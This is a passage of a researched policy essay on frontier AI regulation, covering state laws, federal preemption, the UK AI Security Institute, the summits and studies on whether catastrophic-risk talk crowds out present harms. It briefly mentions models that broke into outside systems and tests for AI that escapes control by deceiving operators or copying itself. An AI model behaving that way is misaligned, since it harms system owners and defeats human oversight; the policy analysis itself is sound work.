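People who want stricter frontier rules object to more than the definition of an incident. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that disclosure sets no minimum standard of safety. It also warns that California will have to find violations through media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

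Two developers can both comply with SB 53 even if one accepts a hundred times as much risk as the other. For example, one might refuse to release a model if the annual chance of a catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000, while the other accepts a chance of 1 in 100. Both comply if they publish their limits and keep to them. Customers and journalists can compare the two documents, but the people who would die in an attack may not be customers of either company.

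Disclosure still has some value. It gives whistleblowers a written promise to hold their employer to, and it gives courts evidence of what a careful developer does. It also suits a field where experts can't yet agree on a safe level, since a bad standard written into law might last for years. This argument for SB 53 was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. Companies have since tested many models, and two companies have disclosed that models broke into outside systems.

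Critics from the other side object that the law ignores harms that are already happening. It would not help the 100,000 people in the benefits example, though their loss may be more certain than any pandemic. Newsom made a related complaint that SB 1047 did not consider whether an AI system involved critical decisions or sensitive data. Wiener has replied that SB 53 was not meant to cover every risk from AI.

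His reply is legally convincing. SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place and does not prevent California from regulating benefits software. Whether the reply is also politically convincing depends on whether legislators pass those other laws. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days, so the long fight over SB 1047 had not stopped that work. MultiState reports that New York also passed rules on chatbots and synthetic media in the same year as the RAISE Act. But the number of bills doesn't show how strong they are, or what legislators might have passed with more time.

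Companies have a different complaint, that separate state laws create a "patchwork", a word Levi and colleagues use. That description fits AI law as a whole but fits frontier law less well. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three state frontier laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws share a compute threshold, a revenue threshold and a definition of catastrophe. A large developer can write one framework for all three, report incidents by the shortest deadline, and hire one auditor for Illinois.

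The states have also prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act if that law is at least substantially equivalent and requires independent audits. This reduces duplicate work without giving up the state's standard.

### When a federal law overrides state protections

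Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. This choice matters as much as the federal duties. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws on model development.

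There is a reasonable case for overriding state frontier laws in exchange for federal duties. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and testing one for weapons risks may require classified knowledge that only the federal government has. If one competent national regulator takes over, fifty state regulators add little. The case holds as long as the federal law overrides state laws only on the matters its own duties cover.

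Trouble starts if the override is broader than the duties. Imagine a federal act whose duties concern only catastrophic risk, but which blocks all state laws on how companies develop models:

| State rule | Blocked by the override? | Federal duty in its place? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audits of frontier developers | Probably | Only if the federal act requires audits |
| A test for racial bias before a company releases a general-purpose model | Yes | None |
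| A duty on model developers to correct bias that makers of hiring tools report | Open to dispute | None |
| A duty on employers to check the hiring software they use | Probably not, because it governs use | None needed |

In the second row, the frontier law limits broader protections. The federal act replaces the state's bias test with a test for biological weapons, so the people who would have benefited from the state rule are worse off than if Congress had passed nothing. Employers would still have duties, but they cannot retrain the model.

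Crowding out normally happens because time and attention are limited, and it is hard to prove. An overbroad override would instead remove protections directly, and anyone could find the cause in its text. The companies that benefit could accept frontier duties in exchange for escaping many other state rules, even if they did not care about catastrophe at all.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will use 125 times as much compute by the end of the three-year override. A state that noticed a new harm in the first year could not write a rule for developers until the fourth, and Congress might extend the override before then.

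Illinois already has a small version of the problem. California's SB 53 blocks new local laws only if they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois's SB 315 makes regulating "artificial intelligence frontier models" an exclusive state power, with no such limit. On a broad reading, Chicago could not require a bias test for a chatbot built on a frontier model, even though SB 315 contains nothing about bias. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but the legislature could have avoided the question by adding a few words to limit the clause.

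Groups often assumed to be rivals have joined in opposing a federal ceiling. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, which work largely on present harms, as well as the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, which focus on advanced AI. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that would leave states free to go further. They gave priority to frontier safety measures, which they described as the minimum, and mentioned safety rules for children's chatbots among other measures that deserve attention.

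By December the proposals in Congress had moved towards this position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
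| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department, with evaluators inside AI companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

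The main practical difference is who has to act first. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a developer needs the regulator's approval before release, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays the model. If the government can only block releases, the model goes ahead unless officials find a problem in time. Licensing is therefore safer if a release could be irreversible, as with open weights, but it is much more burdensome if the law covers many harmless models. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

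The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what SB 1047 attempted, because its liability provisions would give developers a reason to prevent harm even where no rule specifies how. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The White House has set a much earlier deadline for one measure, with its SI ("super intelligence") Force giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit duty begins.

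None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Illinois's audit requirement would survive all three. Sponsors would still be wise to expressly protect state laws on other subjects, so that courts don't have to decide whether a clause protecting "stronger" laws covers them. A requirement to test for bias, for example, is not a stronger version of a requirement to test for weapons risks.

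The text of the three proposals could easily change, since Congress had passed none of them by 4 December and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Eleven earlier AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but as of September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI.

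Some companies are also promoting weaker versions. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. If he is right, a badly written frontier law could weaken protection against catastrophe as well as against bias.

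## One body narrowed, one forum widened: the UK institute and the AI summits

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and launched the AI Safety Institute, the first state body dedicated to testing advanced AI. Both initially focused on frontier AI, and neither could order a developer to do anything. In February 2025, within days of each other, the institute stopped working on some present harms and the summits turned from severe risks towards jobs, investment and access to AI. The same political pressures were behind both changes. The institute's history bears on whether a focus on frontier risks crowds out work on present harms, while that of the summits bears on whether a broader agenda dilutes attention to severe risks.

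### The first remit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would study everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Its sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), planned tests across that range. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four kinds: whether a model helps people do harm, for example with weapons or cybercrime; how it affects society, including through biased answers, loss of privacy and systemic discrimination; how well its safeguards hold up against attack; and whether it could escape control by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The institute might also develop ways to check training data for bias.

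So the institute focused on frontier models but looked for almost the full range of harms. A frontier body doesn't have to limit itself to catastrophic harms, although the American state laws cover only those.

DSIT also said the institute would not regulate, declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

### The change of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

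In the same announcement, Kyle says the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, says it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute had even invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services. But a plan and a call for grants don't show how many people worked on bias. If very few did, Hogarth's description was roughly right, and the change made less difference in practice than those documents suggest.

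Kyle's defence was that other officials were dealing with bias and discrimination. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) cited two parts of his department's work. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported new ways of tackling both problems, and a programme on AI assurance (independent checking of AI systems) was meant to help the whole economy adopt AI responsibly. Kyle's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, adds that the institute's work did not focus on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

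This argument has some merit. Engineers can test whether a model gives correct instructions for a nerve agent, but they have no special authority to decide whether an unequal result is unfair, which is partly a political question. They can still measure the inequality. The institute could have reported how often a model ranks otherwise identical job applicants differently by race, and left ministers or a court to decide what to do about it.

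Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued that if the government stopped looking at the data companies use to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms.

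Neither objection quite shows that the government put catastrophic risk ahead of present harms. The institute gained a team for two present harms, fraud and child sexual abuse. Meyer thought at the time that the institute had also lost interest in AI escaping control, but later evidence contradicts that. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament that the institute could not ignore risks from the models themselves. Its first grant fund under the new name offered up to £200,000 for research that included human oversight and control of AI, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The government kept the subjects that a home secretary or defence minister would recognise, whatever the scale of the harm, and dropped those that had become politically awkward. These choices fit a focus on security and crime at least as well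 as a focus on catastrophic risk.

### Money, staff and publications

The institute's budget is set to shrink along with its remit. DSIT's research plans allocate it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a cut of 9 percent. If prices rise 2 percent a year, the final £60 million will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices.

By July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). The EU's AI Office, which unlike the institute has powers over developers, had 38 people working on AI safety. These totals don't show how the institute divided its effort before 2025, so they can't show whether it moved money from work on bias to work on weapons risks.

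The AI Security Institute has published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, based on large-scale experiments. Manipulation and persuasion were on the 2023 list of societal impacts, next to bias. Its publication suggests that the institute could keep studying a social issue after the renaming if it could treat that issue as a dangerous capability.

### Who has bias now

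Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias in AI now that the institute would not, and had received no reply by the time he published. The two programmes Kyle named do not replace what the institute might have done, because neither gives a public body the job of testing a frontier model for discrimination before release. One supports people who build remedies, and the other encourages a market in checking.

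In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns online safety and misinformation to the culture department and the equality office to the housing department. It names no department for bias in AI or for AI assurance. In the same month the professional body BCS launched a government-backed group to make AI auditing a recognised profession. Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting to hear which department the group would belong to.

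So a body is still responsible for misinformation. Bias still falls under equality and data protection law, which mostly helps after the harm has happened, as in the EU. As far as the public record shows, nobody took over the earlier testing of the models themselves. Of all the cases so far, this one comes closest to what crowding out predicts, because a frontier body dropped a named present harm and no other body clearly took it up. But worry about catastrophic risk may not have been the cause. The government dropped bias while it was courting AI investment and moving closer to Washington, and both would have been reasons to do so even if nobody had been worried about pandemics.

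### What early access is good for

Most regulators first see a product when it goes on sale or when someone complains. A hospital regulator can examine how a hospital uses a model but will rarely see the model before its developer has finished it. The institute can see models that early because the main developers have signed access agreements with it. It can run the same test on several companies' unreleased models, which no single company can do. It can also use secret knowledge. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can run some national security tests, since a tester who does not know how a weapon works cannot tell whether the model's instructions would succeed.

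One of the institute's published evaluations suggests how much timing matters. It compared the hacking skills of open-weight models and closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January that can break into a common type of hospital software, with filters that stop customers from using it that way. On the institute's newer figures, an open model with similar skill, whose filters anyone can remove, would follow between May and August. The 2025 gap would have given hospitals until some time between July and November to repair their software. The closed developer's safeguards are still worth having, but they mostly delay misuse, and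 the delay is now shorter.

Anyone with enough money could compare released models in this way, but early access gives a warning before release, so the developer has a chance to fix its safeguards and defenders can prepare. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. They also note that safety institutes and independent testers in other countries use its free testing software, Inspect, and that the institute has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do. A general regulator that looked at AI a few times a year would struggle to keep such staff.

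### No power to compel

The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or repair a fault. Because it needs companies' permission to test their models, it also has a reason to be tactful about what it finds. Still, in November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

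The US government interrupted the institute's access in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying this was "because they're American companies" and reports that the stated aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request also reportedly affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. The institute can use a launched model as any customer can, but by then it is too late to advise on the release, and the public version has filters that can hide what the underlying model can do.

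The White House reversed the request after 17 days, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a sign of a softer American line on international safety work. Those 17 days are between a twelfth and a seventh of the time available, given a lead of four to seven months over open models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, and that a power to compel companies would require legislation. The government announced plans in October to change some laws on AI security and set up a new incident response (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*), but a month later the institute still depended on companies' goodwill.

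A British statute would solve the problem only if the company simply preferred not to share. If the American government forbade sharing, the company would face contradictory orders. Britain's last resort would then be to keep the model out of its own market, which would hurt British customers and might not change American policy. The EU could face the same difficulty when it uses its power to require access.

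Still, legal power has not yet led to more testing than voluntary cooperation has. The institute examined more than 30 models without such power, while the European Commission, which has it, had not announced a formal proceeding by early December. A better comparison will be possible in a year or two, when a company has refused to cooperate with one of them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They propose, among other things, that it help private assurance firms become trusted providers, for instance by setting requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. They accept that ministers would have to widen its mandate. The proposal would bring the institute into assurance, one of the two places where Kyle had said bias would be dealt with, although they propose it to promote security and growth.

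### The American counterpart

The United States and Singapore founded similar bodies at about the same time as Britain, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "Safety", as the British institute's had, but testing expanded. According to CSIS, CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements it assesses what a model can do, and what that means for national security, before the model is released to the public.

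Anthropic's Mythos model nearly led to stricter rules. In April 2026 the company restricted the release of Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of software flaws without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme in which participating companies can give the government access to models before release. The testing framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not judge what a participating company agrees to.

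"Voluntary" is a slightly misleading word here, because the administration has other means of pressure. On 12 June it used export controls to block access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for anyone who was not a US citizen. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October a new presidential task force said that developers must report security incidents. A company that may soon need the government's permission to sell abroad will hesitate to refuse a government test.

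CAISI therefore has the backing of a government that can put pressure on developers, which the British institute lacks when the developers are American. But the White House has used this leverage mainly to decide who gets a model and in what order. It hasn't told developers how much risk is too much, and nothing in CSIS's description of the agreements or the June order concerns discrimination. Americans probably got more testing than a purely voluntary scheme would have produced, but they got no more public accountability.

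### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits, by contrast, widened their scope. Each ended with a declaration, so readers can trace what governments were willing to sign from one summit to the next.

| Summit | Severe risks in the main text | What governments promised | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Central: warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To identify shared risks and build policies on them | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
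| Seoul, May 2024 | Central and specific: biological and chemical weapons, models that evade oversight | To work out thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) |
| Paris, February 2025 | A short passage that looks back at the first two summits | A platform for public-interest AI, and work on jobs and energy use | About 60 countries, without the US and the UK |
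| New Delhi, February 2026 | Security and trust are one theme among seven | Voluntary initiatives | More than 80 countries, including the US and China |

Besides catastrophic risk, the Bletchley Declaration mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, and it listed disinformation among the dangers that frontier models might amplify. But most of the text led up to the joint programme at the end, which dealt with frontier risk.

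The Seoul summit produced the most detail. Ministers there described the novice's problem almost exactly, saying that a model could help people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also promised to develop proposals on thresholds in time for the French summit, and companies made their own safety commitments at the same meeting in Seoul.

The Paris text did not mention the thresholds. Its passage on safety praised the earlier meetings and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only danger it promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the reliability of information. The organisers had also changed the name from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit, and India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. CSIS describes the summits as moving away from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

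### Why the severe risks faded

On the dilution reading, the thresholds were left unfinished because the agenda widened. Once governments also had to agree on work, energy, culture and access to computing, they had less time and text for severe risks, and no one was responsible for finishing the thresholds. The missing thresholds are better evidence for this reading than the changed names, because a summit can add subjects and still keep its promises, and ministers had promised the thresholds by a set date.

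The obvious rival explanation, the change of government in Washington, can explain why nobody restored the thresholds but not why the agenda was already so wide. President Trump had returned to office a few weeks before the Paris meeting, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so a text with thresholds would have had little effect without American support, even if the French had drafted one. But France had chosen the new name and the broader themes before the American election of November 2024.

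Economic competition explains more of that. France used the summit to announce €109 billion of planned investment in AI, and a host that wants companies to build data centres has little reason to spend two days on the damage their products might do. The UK government had the same motive. Kyle presented the renaming of the institute as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", on the day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic.

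The growth from 28 signatory countries to more than 80 probably also lowered the average signatory's interest in thresholds. A government with no frontier developer gains little from arguing about when a model becomes too dangerous to release, since it won't be making that decision. It may gain a good deal from cheaper computing or from models that work in its languages. People who wanted wider participation would call this shift a correction, because the Bletchley agenda reflected the worries of the few countries that were invited. They have a point, but people in countries without a frontier developer could still die in a pandemic that a model helped cause.

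Britain and the United States, however, refused to sign the Paris statement. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, its objection was that the statement had been diluted. Meyer reads Britain's refusal as part of an effort to stay close to Trump. He also reports that many observers had expected the Americans to object to the language on inclusion and digital divides. If both readings are right, the broader text gained the support of dozens of smaller countries but lost that of the two governments with the most experience testing frontier models.

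These explanations work together, and comparing the institute with the summits helps to separate them. Both faced American pressure and a desire for growth in the same week, yet the institute dropped bias and kept severe risks, while the summits dropped most of their detail on severe risks and added inclusion. Those pressures alone don't explain the difference. The institute had specialist staff, a budget, and agreements with developers, all of which were useful for testing dangerous capabilities and would have been a significant loss to abandon. The summits had no permanent staff, and each new host rewrote the agenda. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that severe risks are more likely to keep receiving attention from a permanent body than from summits with changing hosts, and that work on bias might have fared better in 2025 with its own institute.

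### What lasted

The parts of the summit process that lasted mostly had an organisation behind them. At Bletchley, governments agreed to a "State of the Science" report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a secretariat in the British institute. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in an interim version before Seoul and in full before Paris and New Delhi, regardless of each host's agenda. Kyle cited the report in 2025 when he told Parliament that the renamed institute still had to consider dangers from the models themselves. But its terms rule out policy recommendations, so it can describe the evidence for a threshold but can't propose one.

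Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations similar to the UK institute in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. These organisations can share methods, but most will have even less influence over an American or Chinese developer than the UK does.

Severe risk may now return to international politics through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants the group to agree a compact on AI. He relied on the institute's letter, which warned that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed that the institute was highly uncertain about this. His principles include human control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI, along with making the most of its benefits. Verification would go further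 than anything in the four summit declarations, if it survives negotiation among twenty governments with different aims for AI. The leaders do not meet until November 2027, and Burnham himself said the world could not wait that long.

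## Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The British institute dropped bias as a topic, and the EU postponed its rules on hiring software, while both were working on frontier risk. Critics of catastrophic-risk warnings had predicted something like this in 2023. Other causes explain much of both changes, but researchers have directly tested some parts of the critics' argument.

### The critics' argument

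At the end of March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter, which had cited their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that people and companies are already doing harm with automated systems by exploiting workers, taking data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. On this view, talk of machines with minds of their own obscures who is responsible. If a bank's software turns away Black applicants, a regulator can question both the people at the bank who chose it and the people who sold it.

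Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and had the Musk Foundation as a major donor.

The journal *Nature* gave two further reasons in a June 2023 editorial, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. First, it argued, the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which helps technology companies attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, the image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, AI Now's director, told *Nature* that letters by industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks are not constructive, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a published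 reply.

*Nature*'s point about regulation is out of date in one respect, since three American states have regulated frontier developers because of catastrophic risk. But those laws don't require the same companies to do anything about discrimination.

The critics' argument contains four claims that need different evidence:

- Public attention: people who hear about catastrophe worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs.

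- Research money: funders and laboratories pay for work on catastrophe that would otherwise have gone to present harms.

- Legislative time: lawmakers who work on frontier bills pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms.

- The power to define risk: the people who warn of catastrophe get to decide which harms count.

### What five headlines did to readers

The best evidence on public attention comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

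The researchers divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in topic but not in tone.

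Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, those who read about existential threats should have rated immediate risks lower.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
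|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
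| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-value measures how likely chance alone would be to produce an effect at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted values set a stricter standard.

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause an existential disaster. The effect was positive in nine of the ten comparisons, including all but one of those on immediate harm, though most of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. In the June experiment, every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and the immediate harms as more likely.

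The exception is the second study's drop of 0.42 points, which is what the critics would expect and only just missed the adjusted standard. The third study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the third study's 95 percent range at about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely among the Americans it recruited. But half of the second study's participants were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. Either difference might matter, and another study with British participants would be worth running.

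Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones. "Automatically" is the right word, because the experiments measured what people thought soon after reading five headlines. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments tested the effect of a few more headlines rather than that of the whole year's coverage.

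They also provide little evidence about the other three claims. A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten without having to choose between them, but a foundation with $10 million has to decide how to divide it, and a legislature has a fixed number of days in session. Officials may also hear the same warning from company executives many times over several years.

### When people have to choose

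An October 2025 test of messages about AI made people choose among them, so they could not call everything important. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages displayed at random. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages.

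Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, which suggests that people find it easier to care about a novice with a biological weapon than about human extinction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it ranked fourth of six.

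If extinction had captured the public's attention, it should have scored higher than it did. But none of the six themes was bias or discrimination, the harms most prominent in the critics' work. The closest theme, inequality, scored poorly. Chatbots that harm children may draw more of ordinary voters' attention away from biased hiring software than rogue AI does.

Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk. He and his colleagues conclude that people who fear catastrophe should campaign on jobs and children, because public pressure on those subjects could also produce rules against extreme risks. If campaigners took this advice, concern about catastrophe would bring more publicity to some present harms. The test doesn't show that the plan would work, since a parent who wants age limits on chatbots may not care about a rule on model weights.

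Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to it. In their 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. So talk of catastrophe could distract officials and funders from present harms even if it doesn't distract the public.

### Research money

The available figures do not show philanthropic money leaving the critics' organisations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to the institute that Gebru founded rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more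 than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

These figures are old and cover only a few organisations. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the August decisions may reflect their staff's views before the warnings. Ford was also never likely to fund tests of biological weapons knowledge. Crowding out is more plausible where one manager divides one budget, as in a government institute or a company laboratory. The British institute is the nearest example so far. Companies rarely publish how they divide their research staff.

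*Mind the Gap!*, a 2025 study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and about 5 percent of the papers supplied over 85 percent of the links between the two fields. This separation suggests that a funder that switched from ethics to safety would mostly be paying different people to study different problems, but it doesn't show that any funder has switched.

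### Legislative time

State lawmakers have addressed both kinds of risk. Hartley (2026) reports in *AI regulation is coming to your state* that legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills by March 2026, more than in all of 2024. California enacted 24 AI laws in 2024 and 2025, including its frontier law, rules on companion chatbots and a duty to disclose the sources of training data. Hartley opposes most such laws and presents their number as a problem.

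Lawmakers have kept passing new laws on present harms. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" in May 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban almost three months after it passed and days before it was due to take effect. A judge refused to block it, partly because of that delay, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

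But Colorado, which had the most ambitious American law on discrimination by AI, has replaced it with a weaker one.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in decisions about matters like jobs, loans and housing. Their makers and users would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act also required risk management programmes and impact assessments, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. It was the kind of general framework with binding duties that supporters of the broad approach want.

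Colorado's AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime", and he soon formed a working group to revise it. An attempt to amend it failed in the spring of 2025. That August he put the law on the agenda of a special session called mainly to close a $750 million state budget gap. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that lawmakers seemed to have a deal with consumer advocates and technology companies on the Sunday night, but that it had collapsed by Monday morning. Lawmakers instead moved the law's starting date from February to 30 June 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of the bill, voted against the delay and said that big technology companies "do not want any liability".

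xAI then sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case on the company's side two weeks later. In the view of the Justice Department (2026), the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that companies would have to prevent unintended differences in outcome by race or sex, while the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April the court suspended enforcement at the request of both xAI and the state.

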